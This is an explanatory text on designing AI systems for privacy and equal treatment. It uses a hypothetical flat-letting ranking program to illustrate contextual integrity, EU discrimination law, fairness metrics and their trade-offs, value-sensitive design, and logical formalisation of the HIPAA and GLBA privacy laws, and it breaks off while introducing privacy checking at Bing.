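# Building Privacy and Non-Discrimination into AI Systems: Written Rules and Chosen Training Data

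## Two ways to build a value into an AI system

Building a value into an AI system means designing it so that its ordinary use respects something that matters to people, such as privacy or equal treatment. The two main ways to do this are to write the value into a program as explicit rules, and to train a model and try to shape its behaviour by choosing and preparing the training examples.

A hypothetical letting company illustrates the difference. It owns 600 flats and receives about forty applications for each vacancy. It wants software to rank the applicants so that its staff can read the highest-ranked applications first.

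### One ranking program, built twice

For the rule-based version, an engineer works with the letting staff to write rules for ranking applicants. Every applicant starts with 50 points. Anyone whose rent would exceed 35% of household income loses 30. Each year of rent paid on time to a private landlord earns five points, up to 25. The result is a symbolic system, a program whose behaviour follows from rules that people wrote and can read. An applicant with four years of on-time payments and a rent within the 35% limit scores 70, and anyone who has the rules can check that score by hand.

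For the learned version, the engineer fits a statistical model to 9,000 old applications, each marked with the staff's decision, instead of writing scoring rules. The model uses the same form to estimate how likely the staff would have been to accept an applicant. Its behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit the training data. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) draws the same distinction between older "expert systems", which ran on hand-crafted rules, and machine learning, where a model learns its task from experience. If the company's learned model marks down people on tight budgets, it learned to do so from the staff's past decisions.

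The designer of the rule-based version can edit any rule directly. If she removes the points for private landlords, she knows exactly which scores will change. The learned version has no written rules to edit, but she can choose which old applications go in, which answers on the form the model receives, which outcome it predicts and how heavily each example counts. After training, she can test the model on made-up applicants and correct its output. Most of these choices affect the scores indirectly, through training, so she has to check the model's output to see what changed.

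Bias also enters the two kinds of system differently. Hanssen and Nichele (2019), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, give the example of a symbolic program in which someone has represented "nurse" as "female", a fault that a reader can find and correct. For a neural network, they call the dataset the sole source of bias, on the grounds that the training algorithm is only arithmetic. But the choice of what to predict seems to be a source of bias too. Using the same 9,000 files, one engineer could train a system to predict whom the staff accepted, and another could train one to predict who later paid the rent (which the company knows only for the people it accepted). The two systems would rank people differently and be unfair in different ways. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, are more accurate when they argue that somebody must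 always tell a learning system which features to attend to, and that this choice already involves a moral position.

### Equal treatment

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as ethnicity or sex, on which the law forbids unequal treatment. For ethnic origin, the main EU law is Directive 2000/43/EC, which covers employment and also goods and services available to the public, including housing (European Commission, 2006). Article 2 of the directive (2000) distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. The first, direct discrimination, is treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of ethnic origin. A rule that deducted ten points from Roma applicants would be a clear example.

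Indirect discrimination does not require such a rule. It occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Suppose that most families from one ethnic minority in this town have only ever rented public housing. Those families would get none of the five points awarded for each year with a private landlord, even if they had paid their rent on time for twenty years. The company may want reliable tenants, which is a legitimate aim, but it would struggle to explain why paying a public landlord on time is worse evidence of reliability than paying a private one on time.

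A defendant can justify indirect discrimination but, outside narrow exceptions, not direct discrimination, so the outcome of a case can depend on which one the court finds. The difference is not always obvious. A Danish law required the demolition or sale of public housing in certain areas. One criterion for these areas was that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" had made up more than half of the residents over the last five years. The High Court of Eastern Denmark asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether this was direct or indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin.

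A proxy is a piece of information that a system is allowed to use but that correlates with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it, as a postcode can for ethnicity in a segregated city. An engineer can write a proxy into a rule without noticing, and a model can learn to use one from its training data without anyone pointing it out.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. This theory fits the letting company better than the common ideas of privacy as secrecy or as personal control over information, since nobody could rent a flat there without disclosing an income. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) mentions that building owners expect financial details from tenants, and holds that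 tenants trade away no privacy by supplying them, because the flow is appropriate.

To describe a flow fully, one has to fill in five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on (the applicant)
- the recipient, who gets it (the letting company)
- the subject, whom it is about (again the applicant)
- the type of information (three months of payslips)
- the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle (in confidence, to decide this application)

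Changing any one of them can turn a proper flow into a violation. If the company forwards the payslips to an insurer, the recipient has changed. If it gets them from the applicant's employer without asking, the sender and the terms have changed. Consent is one of many possible transmission principles, although website privacy notices are written as if it were the only thing that mattered.

Nissenbaum presumes in favor of an established norm but allows that a departure from it may be justified. To decide, she compares the old and new practices by the interests they affect, by wider ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. For instance, patients who fear that their records will leak may avoid doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine regardless of the balance of individual interests.

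The learned version of the ranking program is somewhat harder for the theory to handle. When the company trains a model on old applications, the payslips stay with the company that received them. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information are unchanged, but the use is new. The terms of the original flow can cover this if someone thought to include "for this decision only". Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has pressed for making use a sixth parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. She also concedes that raw signals such as mouse clicks pose a harder problem. A record of how long an applicant hesitated over the income box has no settled meaning in renting flats, so no norm governs it, yet a model may still infer something from it.

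Building in a value "by design" means addressing it while deciding how a system will work and continuing to do so once the system runs. Article 25 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, makes this a duty for personal data. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the rental case that is the letting company, even if it bought the software. The controller must adopt technical and organisational measures that put data-protection principles into effect, both when it chooses its means of processing and during the processing, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. By default it may process only the data that each specific purpose requires, which limits how much it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The European Data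 Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, expects controllers to be able to show that their measures are effective, according to a summary of its *Guidelines on Data Protection by Design & Default*. Article 25 leaves the controller to work out which measures suit its own case. The training chapter *Regulating AI by Design* explains that the EU's AI Act instead concentrates on technical measures in the AI system, some of which a provider must meet before selling it. The GDPR is under revision, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their negotiating position.

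### When a system embodies a value

Measures meant to build a value into a system can fail. In 2020 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a test for whether they succeed. A system embodies a value only if people designed it for that value and its proper use serves the value because of that design. A badly designed pacemaker fails the second condition, since its makers meant it to serve the patient's well-being but it does not. A bread knife fails the first condition for killing, since it can kill but nobody designed it to.

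The test distinguishes intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are those the designers had in mind, embodied values are those the design achieves when people use the system properly, and realised values are those that actually result from its use. Suppose the letting company wants equal treatment and deletes the ethnicity field, but the program still uses postcode, which acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The company intended equal treatment, but the program does not embody it. Now suppose the program ranks applicants fairly, and staff skip down the list to surnames they find familiar. The program may then embody equal treatment while the company fails to realise it. Retraining or disciplining the staff might fix the second fault but not the first, which needs a new design.

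Van de Poel argues against judging a system simply by its results, because they appear only after it is in use. Some results also reflect misuse or bad luck, so one crash, for example, does not show that a car is unsafe.

Van de Poel's account deals less well with harm that nobody intended but that keeps happening. A recommender system may steadily push its users into echo chambers, but the account does not count this as an embodied disvalue because no one designed the system to do it. Van de Poel replies that once such harm recurs, the designers acquire an obligation to redesign the system, and that in the meantime we can say it fails to embody the corresponding good. This reply mostly works, but it makes the test better at crediting a system with a value than at faulting it for harm. Indirect discrimination law does not require bad intent, and a rejected applicant has little reason to care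 whether the system embodied the disadvantage or merely produced it regularly.

Van de Poel counts the people who operate an AI system and the rules they work under as parts of the system, along with the software, and a value can be built in through any of these. For example, an office rule that staff must write down a reason whenever they depart from the model's ranking could do as much for equal treatment as changing the model.

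An adaptive system can change until its normal use no longer serves a value it once embodied, which Van de Poel calls disembodying. If the company's fair model retrains every month on the latest staff decisions, it could drift back towards the habits that the engineer had removed. Written rules do not change by themselves, but the town may change in ways that make a harmless criterion harmful.

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence of a closely related loss in how well models judge privacy. The researchers gave six language models further training, or fine-tuning, on 3,000 synthetic exchanges with an office assistant. In one version of the data, the assistant asked the user before drawing on emails or files. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking, which was appropriate for its role, and the data contained no privacy violations.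 The researchers then tested the models on 493 unrelated scenarios about whether sharing a piece of information suits the context. Models trained on the assistant that asked first lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy, while those trained on the one that didn't ask lost 70.2% on average. A relative loss of that size would reduce a model's accuracy from 90% to about 27%.

Real conversations had a milder effect. Two of the models lost between 17% and 24% on the privacy tests after training on empathetic dialogues or customer-support chats, and hardly anything after training on school mathematics. The usual checks did not detect this loss, which should worry a designer most. For the models trained on real conversations, scores on a test of resistance to harmful requests changed by at most 2%, and general knowledge held steady or improved. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer ones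 have long since overtaken, so the exact figures may not carry over. Developers also retrained these models, whereas van de Poel discusses systems that adapt themselves. In either case, the letting company should repeat the privacy tests after every retraining, even when it has nothing to do with privacy.

### Top-down and bottom-up

The choice between rules and examples is older than today's models. In machine ethics, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished a top-down approach, in which designers pick ethical rules and build a decision procedure around them, from a bottom-up approach, in which the machine learns to tell right from wrong without following any one theory. Charisi and colleagues associate the top-down approach with symbolic methods and the bottom-up approach with learning.

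In one top-down design, a program held a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and chose the available action that was least unethical by that ranking. In a bottom-up design, researchers gave a program pairs of actions. They marked the more ethical action in each pair and used whole numbers to rate the degree of harm, benefit or respect for autonomy in each action. The program worked out a general preference rule from the pairs. People could read that rule, so a learned rule is not necessarily opaque.

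Charisi and colleagues find that symbolic methods work best where designers can foresee the situations that will arise, because engineers can then verify the system before anyone uses it. But designers have to reduce an abstract idea to a single simplified interpretation, much as the letting company's rules defined "affordable" as 35% of income. Learning may handle unforeseen cases better, but it is hard to certify that a learned system meets any particular requirement.

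In 2017 the same group knew of no working system that combined the two for ethical reasoning. That is now out of date, because many current systems combine a language model that learned from data, written instructions for how it should behave, and ordinary program code that checks what goes in and out. The letting company could do something similar on a small scale by having a learned model rank the applicants and writing a rule that keeps their postcodes from reaching it.

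## Turning privacy and equal treatment into requirements that can be tested

"Respect privacy" is too vague for an engineer to write as code or to check a trained model against. Whichever version of the ranking program the letting company builds, she first needs requirements. A requirement states what a system must do to respect a value in a particular setting, precisely enough to test. One example is "The program deletes a rejected applicant's payslips within 30 days of the decision." To test it, she can submit a made-up application, reject it and search the company's servers for the payslips on day 31.

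### From value to norm to requirement

Van de Poel's values hierarchy is a three-level tool for turning values into design requirements. Values such as privacy are at the top. Norms are in the middle and spell out what respecting a value means in a particular context. The bottom level consists of design requirements that engineers can carry out.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, use privacy as their example. The people affected by a system might interpret privacy as three norms: they give informed consent to the processing of their data, the data stay confidential, and they can have the data erased. The designers might then implement consent as an explicit opt-in and confidentiality as homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that remain encrypted.

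None of these steps is a deduction. Someone can consistently agree that privacy matters and deny that it requires an opt-in here. Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that the same norms may be insufficient or irrelevant in another context, and renting a flat seems to be such a context. An applicant who needs somewhere to live will tick any box she must tick to apply, so her consent protects her very little. The idea of privacy doesn't determine the number 30 in the deletion rule either. Somebody has to choose it by weighing the applicant's interest in early deletion against the company's need to answer complaints.

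Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the value means. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, uses a health app to show that three conceptions of privacy lead to three designs. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. If privacy is contextual integrity, the designers must first establish the norms for sharing medical data and then build the app to follow them. For the letting company, the third conception would support a requirement that no payslip ever reaches an insurer, whatever boxes the applicant has ticked. For the learned version, the engineer might add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation.

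Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. A requirement may be a means to the norm above it, or a goal that contributes to that norm. It may also just enable the norm or remove an obstacle to it. For instance, an access log helps the company catch staff who open files without a reason, though it does not keep payslips confidential by itself. Reading upwards can expose a bad rule, such as the points for private landlords, which leave out equally good evidence of reliability.

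Equal treatment can go through the same steps. The ban on direct discrimination is one norm. The engineer can turn it into a requirement that an applicant's score stay the same when only the surname or place of birth changes, and test this with pairs of made-up applications. The ban on indirect discrimination is another norm, but it is harder to test because it involves comparing groups, and someone must decide what to compare.

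The two values also affect each other. Aizenberg and van den Hoven observe that privacy can support equality, since a decision-maker who never learns a personal detail cannot favour anyone because of it. But the company needs to know people's ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, and privacy is a reason not to ask. Van de Poel lists several ways to handle such a conflict, including specifying a value in a different but still adequate way. The company could ask about ethnicity on a separate, voluntary form that only the person running the tests can see.

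### Three measures of equal treatment

Suppose the program shortlists some applicants and not others. Let S = 1 mean that the program shortlists an applicant, and let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would pay every month's rent on time in the first year. P(S = 1 | A) is the probability that the program shortlists someone from group A. Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness between two groups, and three come up very often.

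- **Demographic parity:** the program shortlists the same share of each group. P(S = 1 | A) = P(S = 1 | B).
- **Equalised odds:** the program shortlists the same share of each group's on-time payers, and also the same share of each group's other applicants. P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, B), and P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(S = 1 | Y = 0, B). The first of these shares is the true positive rate and the second is the false positive rate.
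- **Equal predictive value:** the same share of each group's shortlisted applicants would pay on time. P(Y = 1 | S = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1, B).

The measures differ in how easily the company can check them. Checking demographic parity requires only the shortlists and the applicants' groups. Checking predictive value also requires payment records, which the company has only for people who got a flat. Equalised odds is the hardest to check because it depends on whether rejected applicants would have paid, which the company never finds out.

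An invented example shows how a program can meet one measure of equal treatment and fail another. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. The base rate, meaning the share who would pay on time, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The program has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay on time | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
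| Would not pay on time | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, shortlisted | 10 | 16 |
| Shortlisted in total | 50 | 32 |
| Predictive value | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The program satisfies equalised odds exactly but fails demographic parity, because it shortlists 50% of one group and 32% of the other. It also fails on predictive value. Staff who noticed that half of the shortlisted people from group B paid late might start to distrust everyone from that group.

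The engineer could try to equalize the predictive value by setting a stricter cut-off for group B. If the program then shortlisted eight on-time payers and two others from that group, its predictive value would be 80% for both groups. But it would now reject 12 of group B's 20 on-time payers, compared with 10 of group A's 50. A separate cut-off for an ethnic group might also be direct discrimination. She could instead aim for demographic parity by shortlisting 50 people from group B. At most 20 of them would pay on time, so the predictive value could not exceed 40%.

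### Why the measures conflict

A better program would not necessarily remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives it from an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of on-time payers whom the program misses. The right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 for group A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 for group B. Both products equal 0.2, the false positive rate in each group. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ.

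The conflict therefore arises when base rates differ and the shortlist includes both people who will pay and people who won't. A program that shortlisted only people certain to pay would avoid it, even if it left out many others who would have paid.

Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict when two groups have different base rates. The share of a group that the program shortlists is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If both groups have the same error rates, their shares can match only when TPR equals FPR. The program is then as likely to shortlist a late payer as an on-time one, which is no better than choosing at random.

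Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to rate black defendants high-risk as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, any cut-off that made the ratings equally predictive would also have to make the error rates unequal.

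Such a gap affects people who did nothing further wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence and that the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among defendants who would never reoffend, Black defendants would then serve an average of 2.4 months longer than white defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that estimate a probability. It sets three conditions. First, scores must match outcomes within each group, so that about 70% of the people in each group who score 70% turn out positive. Second, people who turn out positive must have the same average score in both groups. Third, the same must hold for people who turn out negative. A method can meet all three only if it predicts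 perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but it doesn't help identify who is more likely to turn out positive.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a method can even come close to meeting all three conditions only when its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to the company's written rules, its learned model, and staff who score applicants by instinct. Their setup already assumes that the method has no access to a person's group, so deleting the ethnicity field does not help.

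### Who makes the choice

A system usually can't satisfy every measure, so someone has to choose among them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the people a system affects to take part, through interviews, imagined scenarios and early prototypes, and they urge designers to notice when a participant has gone quiet. They leave open who picks the participants and how to establish that the participants agree. Van de Poel warns that bargaining can produce a compromise that suits the powerful parties but is morally unacceptable.

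In practice, technical staff seem to make most of these choices, and they often start from whatever data they have. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build, study or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. Technical and domain experts interpreted the fairness requirements in nine accounts, and managers did so in four. When asked how they turn fairness concerns into requirements, ten interviewees described starting from problems they found in the data, such as imbalances between groups. Three wrote fairness goals into project documents in a form they could measure or track, and only two described settling the definition with stakeholders or experts. Ten said their organisation kept no official record of fairness requirements.

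Some participants confused fairness with accuracy, and one said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The invented ranking program shows why accuracy is not enough. It is right for 80 of the 100 applicants in each group, but its predictive value is 80% in one group and 50% in the other.

The sample is small, and Boufaied and colleagues recruited it through LinkedIn and personal contacts. But their invitations did not mention fairness, so the sample was not limited to people who already cared about it. The researchers explained fairness to participants who didn't know the concept, which probably made the answers look better informed than ordinary practice is.

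### Requirements for a system that keeps learning

Value sensitive design is an established method for organising this work. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing it before machine learning was common. Designers clarify the values at stake, study the people affected and examine what the technology can do, moving back and forth between the three. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that the method needs some changes for systems that learn.

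In one hypothetical case, a tax office trains a neural network to pick out tax returns for extra scrutiny. The designers exclude ethnicity, and then postcodes as a proxy for it. They also make sure that the training data are representative and that the network does not copy the prejudices of experienced officials. The network may still behave as if it followed a biased rule, even though nobody wrote one and nobody can find one by inspecting the network.

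Umbrello and van de Poel propose three changes. The first is to fill the middle level of the values hierarchy with norms specific to AI, such as removing irrelevant variables and proxies from the data, or introducing a system in small steps with claims that tests could refute.

The second is to separate the values a design promotes from those it must respect. Designers usually turn a promoted value into a criterion to meet as far as possible, and a respected value into a limit the design must not cross. For the letting company, filling flats quickly could be a criterion and equal treatment a limit. A program that broke the limit would then be unacceptable, however quickly it filled flats.

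The third change is to continue the process for as long as the system is in use. The four phases are analysing the context, identifying values, formulating requirements and testing prototypes, and the last phase now extends over the system's whole life. If monitoring reveals an effect that nobody foresaw, the designers repeat the process. This is meant to address the problem that an adaptive system can lose a value it once embodied.

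Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process with Corona Datenspende, an app through which Germans could donate health data during the pandemic. Engineers could address some of the privacy concerns with pseudonyms, local storage and automatic deletion. But using the app was supposed to be voluntary, and an employer could undermine that by requiring staff to install it. Inspecting the software would not reveal this, so they recommend testing the app in progressively larger trials and observing how people behave as well as whether the app works.

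### The formalism trap

One objection to all this is that a formula cannot capture the full meaning of fairness. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the assumption that it can the formalism trap. The first of two problems they see is that mathematics cannot settle which of several conflicting definitions to use, because the choice depends on what the errors do to people. Wrongly rejecting a CV ends that candidate's chances, whereas wrongly passing one only takes up a little of the employer's time at the interview. In criminal justice, a false positive can keep someone locked up, so equal false positive rates may matter most there.

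The second problem is that perhaps no formula can validly describe fairness. Selbst and colleagues give three reasons. Fairness is partly procedural, because firing someone for her race is illegal while firing her for another reason may be lawful, even though the outcome is the same. It depends on context, because people can tell which distinctions are wrongful only if they know the particular society. It is also contestable, because courts, legislatures and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination. A designer who codes one definition therefore takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without telling anyone.

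The first problem is a good reason to choose a measure openly, but hardly a reason to go without one. As for the second, a measure can be evidence of unfairness without defining it. US employment law already uses a measure this way. Under an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate suggests a problem. The employer can then try to show that its test is job-related and necessary, and the person complaining can point to a less discriminatory alternative. In the invented example, group B's rate is 64% of group A's. An employer with those figures would need to explain them, but the figures alone would not decide the case. The EU's rule on indirect discrimination also treats measurable disadvantage as a separate question from whether that disadvantage is justified, which people have to argue.

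*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point in defence of simplification. People who work on different parts of a large system cannot all know everything about it, so they need simplified descriptions to coordinate. It matters whether a description leaves out something important, and who decided that it could. A requirement that records which measure the company chose, and for what purpose, at least gives outsiders something to challenge. The choice is still political, so people can keep contesting the definition, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to settle it once.

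### Whether a value can be inside a system

Some critics make a more radical objection, that nobody can put a value into an AI system. Values are what people consider important, and their meaning shifts. Respect for persons in medicine, for example, came to require informed consent to experiments only in the 1970s. Code is a string of instructions that has no such meaning until people give it one. If "AI" means only the code, the critics argue, then values and AI are different kinds of thing, and neither can contain the other. If it also includes the people and institutions around the code, then values are already part of it, and technology and society continue to shape them together, so a designer does not insert a fixed value.

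The critics cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which a social network showed an advertisement for science and engineering jobs to fewer women than men, although the advertisement was meant to be gender-neutral. The network auctioned advertising space, and other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach young women. The bias came from the auction and the bidders' ideas about who buys things, not from any preference for men in the code.

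Iron Dome, the Israeli anti-missile system, is a harder case for van de Poel. Suppose the system embodies the value of protecting Israeli lives, and attackers then find a tactic that defeats it, although its code hasn't changed. The critics ask whether the system still embodies that value and, if not, who removed it.

Van de Poel can partly answer this with his distinction between embodied and realised values. A new tactic can stop a system from realising a value for a time without changing what people designed it to do. But if the system can no longer protect anyone even when its operators use it properly, it has stopped embodying the value, because the test always depended on use as well as design. He also claims only that embedding a value makes it more likely to be realised in use. The critics accept that redesign can fix some problems if it goes well beyond the code.

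So the objection mostly weakens the metaphor of insertion, but it also affects how to write a requirement. Selbst and colleagues note that a fairness guarantee for a risk score may not hold if judges follow the score in some cases and ignore it in others. For the same reason, the letting company should measure who gets the flats as well as who makes the shortlist, and repeat its tests when the applicants or the staff change, even if the program has not. In the advertising case, the code could have passed every test of whether it ignored gender, but a requirement to compare how many women and men saw the advertisement would have revealed the problem.

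## Writing privacy rules into a program

The letting company's rule that no payslip may reach an insurer looks easy to program, because the engineer can find every place where the software sends a file and block payslips addressed to insurers. A privacy law is harder to program because it contains dozens of rules, with exceptions, deadlines and conditions that call for judgement, and several rules can apply to the same message. The engineer needs a way to combine them into one answer for each message.

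### A logic of permitted flows

Nissenbaum helped to develop such a method from her theory of contextual integrity. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of the theory in formal logic. Conventional access control mainly specifies which users may open which files. The norms in this logic also depend on who the information is about, how it travels, and what the people involved have done before or must do afterwards.

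A positive norm permits a flow *if* some condition holds. For example, the company may send an applicant's details to a credit agency if it is checking her application. A negative norm permits a flow *only if* some condition holds. For example, the company may send bank details to anyone only if the applicant has agreed in writing. A flow is lawful when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm:

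may send = (P1 or P2 or … or Pm) and (N1 and N2 and … and Nn)

A message that fails even one negative norm is unlawful, no matter how many positive norms it satisfies. For example, if the company sends the credit agency an applicant's bank details without her written agreement, the message is unlawful because it fails the negative norm, even though it satisfies the positive one.

Many privacy rules also refer to time. Consent has to come before the flow, and a duty to notify someone may come after it. The logic therefore includes temporal operators, which express conditions such as "at some time in the past", "at every time in the future" and "since".

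Because some duties concern the future, there are two kinds of compliance. An action is weakly compliant if it meets every current requirement, and strongly compliant if it also leaves the company able to meet all its remaining obligations. Suppose an applicant has asked for her file, and the company must send her everything it holds about her within 30 days. Her former landlord then offers a reference on condition that she never sees it. Accepting the reference breaks no rule today, so it is weakly compliant. But it is not strongly compliant, because the company could then answer her request in full only by breaking its promise to the landlord. Barth and colleagues showed that standard procedures for temporal logic can settle several such questions, so a computer can look for the conflict before anyone accepts the reference.

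### From a clause to a formula

In *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) extended this logic and used it to encode every requirement on transmitting information in two US laws. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health information, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) covers the information that banks and other financial institutions hold about consumers. Earlier researchers had mostly encoded a few sample clauses.

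Some clauses are simple, such as one in HIPAA that allows a hospital to disclose health information for treatment. Its formula joins four conditions with "and": the sender is acting as an organisation that HIPAA covers, the recipient is acting as the patient's health care provider, the information is protected health information, and the purpose is treatment.

A GLBA clause on opting out, section 6802(b)(1), shows more of the method. It forbids a financial institution from sharing a consumer's nonpublic personal information with a "nonaffiliated third party" (roughly, a company outside the institution's own group) unless the institution has first given the consumer a chance to refuse. Translating this clause takes four steps.

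1. **Decide what kind of norm it is.** The clause's wording, "may not … unless", means "only if", so this is a negative norm. It has the form "if the clause applies, then its demand must hold".
2. **List the conditions under which it applies.** The sender is acting as a financial institution, the recipient is outside its group, the information is about one of its consumers, and it is nonpublic personal information.
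3. **State the demand.** The institution sent the consumer a notice, and the consumer has not opted out since.
4. **Fix the timing.** A notice sent one minute before the disclosure would give the consumer no chance to reply, so it must be at least *c* days old.

In simplified form, with ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the result is:

(institution ∧ outside recipient ∧ consumer ∧ nonpublic information) → (no opt-out SINCE a notice at least *c* days ago)

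For example, if *c* is 30 and a bank sends the notice on 1 March, a disclosure on 20 March breaks the rule because only 19 days have passed. A disclosure on 10 April complies, unless the customer has opted out by then.

The clause gives no value for *c*. DeYoung and colleagues could leave it as a letter, but a programmer has to choose a number, just as the letting company had to choose 30 days for deleting payslips. The program must also recognise which messages count as notices, and the formula includes no method for doing this.

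An exception to a negative norm gives the sender another way to satisfy it. Using psychotherapy notes normally requires the patient's authorisation, but the therapist who wrote them may use them for treatment without it. An exception to a positive norm adds a condition. For example, a hospital may report suspected abuse only if it informs the victim.

### What the formalisation revealed

HIPAA forbids any transmission it does not list as permitted, so most of its norms are positive, whereas GLBA permits any transmission it does not forbid, so it has no explicit positive norms. DeYoung and colleagues also estimated how much human work it would take to check each disclosure.

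| | HIPAA | GLBA |
|---|---|---|
| Positive norms | 58 | 0 |
| Negative norms | 7 | 5 |
| Exceptions | 19 | 10 |
| All clauses | 84 | 15 |
| Clauses needing no human audit per disclosure | 17 | 8 |
| Clauses needing little or no human audit | 47 | 12 |

The other 37 HIPAA clauses would need substantial work by medical or legal experts. One of them allows a hospital to tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime. Software can check that the patient has died and that the recipient is a police officer, but not whether the hospital suspects a crime. Nearly all the clauses also depend on what a message contains, which a program can't reliably determine from free text. These figures are the researchers' estimates and exclude duties too abstract to formalise, such as GLBA's requirement for standards that keep customer records secure and confidential.

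Organisations can design their procedures so that less has to be checked case by case. If a bank's lawyers approve one annual privacy notice and the bank sends the same text to every customer, nobody has to check each copy. If a hospital's information desk can open only the patient directory and answers only directory enquiries, every disclosure from that desk has the right purpose.

Translating the laws also exposed a gap in GLBA. A company that receives information from a bank may pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. Suppose a bank gives a customer's details to a broker, who lawfully passes them to a marketer. The marketer didn't receive them from a bank, so the restriction doesn't apply and it can pass them to anyone. DeYoung and colleagues thought this was a loophole and wrote a version of the rule that traces information back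 to the institution where it originated. But their version is stricter than the clause Congress passed, so a program that enforced it would block disclosures that the law allows.

The same clause makes the definition of a lawful flow refer to itself, so the definition can have more than one consistent solution. DeYoung and colleagues chose the most permissive one because they thought a formalisation should add no restrictions of its own. They also could not tell whether a stated purpose binds the recipient later. For example, if a hospital gives records to a health authority for disease control, HIPAA does not make clear whether the authority may use them for another lawful purpose.

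DeYoung and colleagues translated the laws by hand, and their translation, including the legal text and explanations, is about 120 pages long. An engineer could now ask a language model for a first draft, but someone would still have to compare each formula with its clause. A draft that closed the marketer's loophole without comment might look like an improvement, but it would misstate the law.

### Checking what the program cannot decide

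A hospital could require someone to approve every doubtful access in advance, but that might delay treatment in an emergency. DeYoung and colleagues recommend allowing such accesses and auditing them afterwards. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, describes an algorithm for these audits. It treats each basic fact in the log as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and outputs the part it couldn't check. It runs again on that part as the log grows. The algorithm may never be able to resolve conditions about beliefs and purposes, so people have to check them. A second algorithm learns from past audits and recommends how often to check different kinds of access, given the audit budget and the cost of violations.

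The letting company could use the same arrangement when it sends a tenant's phone number to a plumber "for repairs". The program can check the sender, the recipient and the type of information, and a member of staff can later check the purpose against the repair records. But if the plumber had no job at that address, this audit would come too late to stop the disclosure.

### Legalease and Grok at Bing

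A formula for lawful data flows is of little use unless someone knows which data a program handles. Finding this out was the main difficulty at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where thousands of developers wrote programs to analyse user data. Lawyers wrote the privacy policy, and employees known as privacy champions interpreted it for each product team. Auditors later asked the developers whether they had followed the advice, and each of these steps could take weeks.

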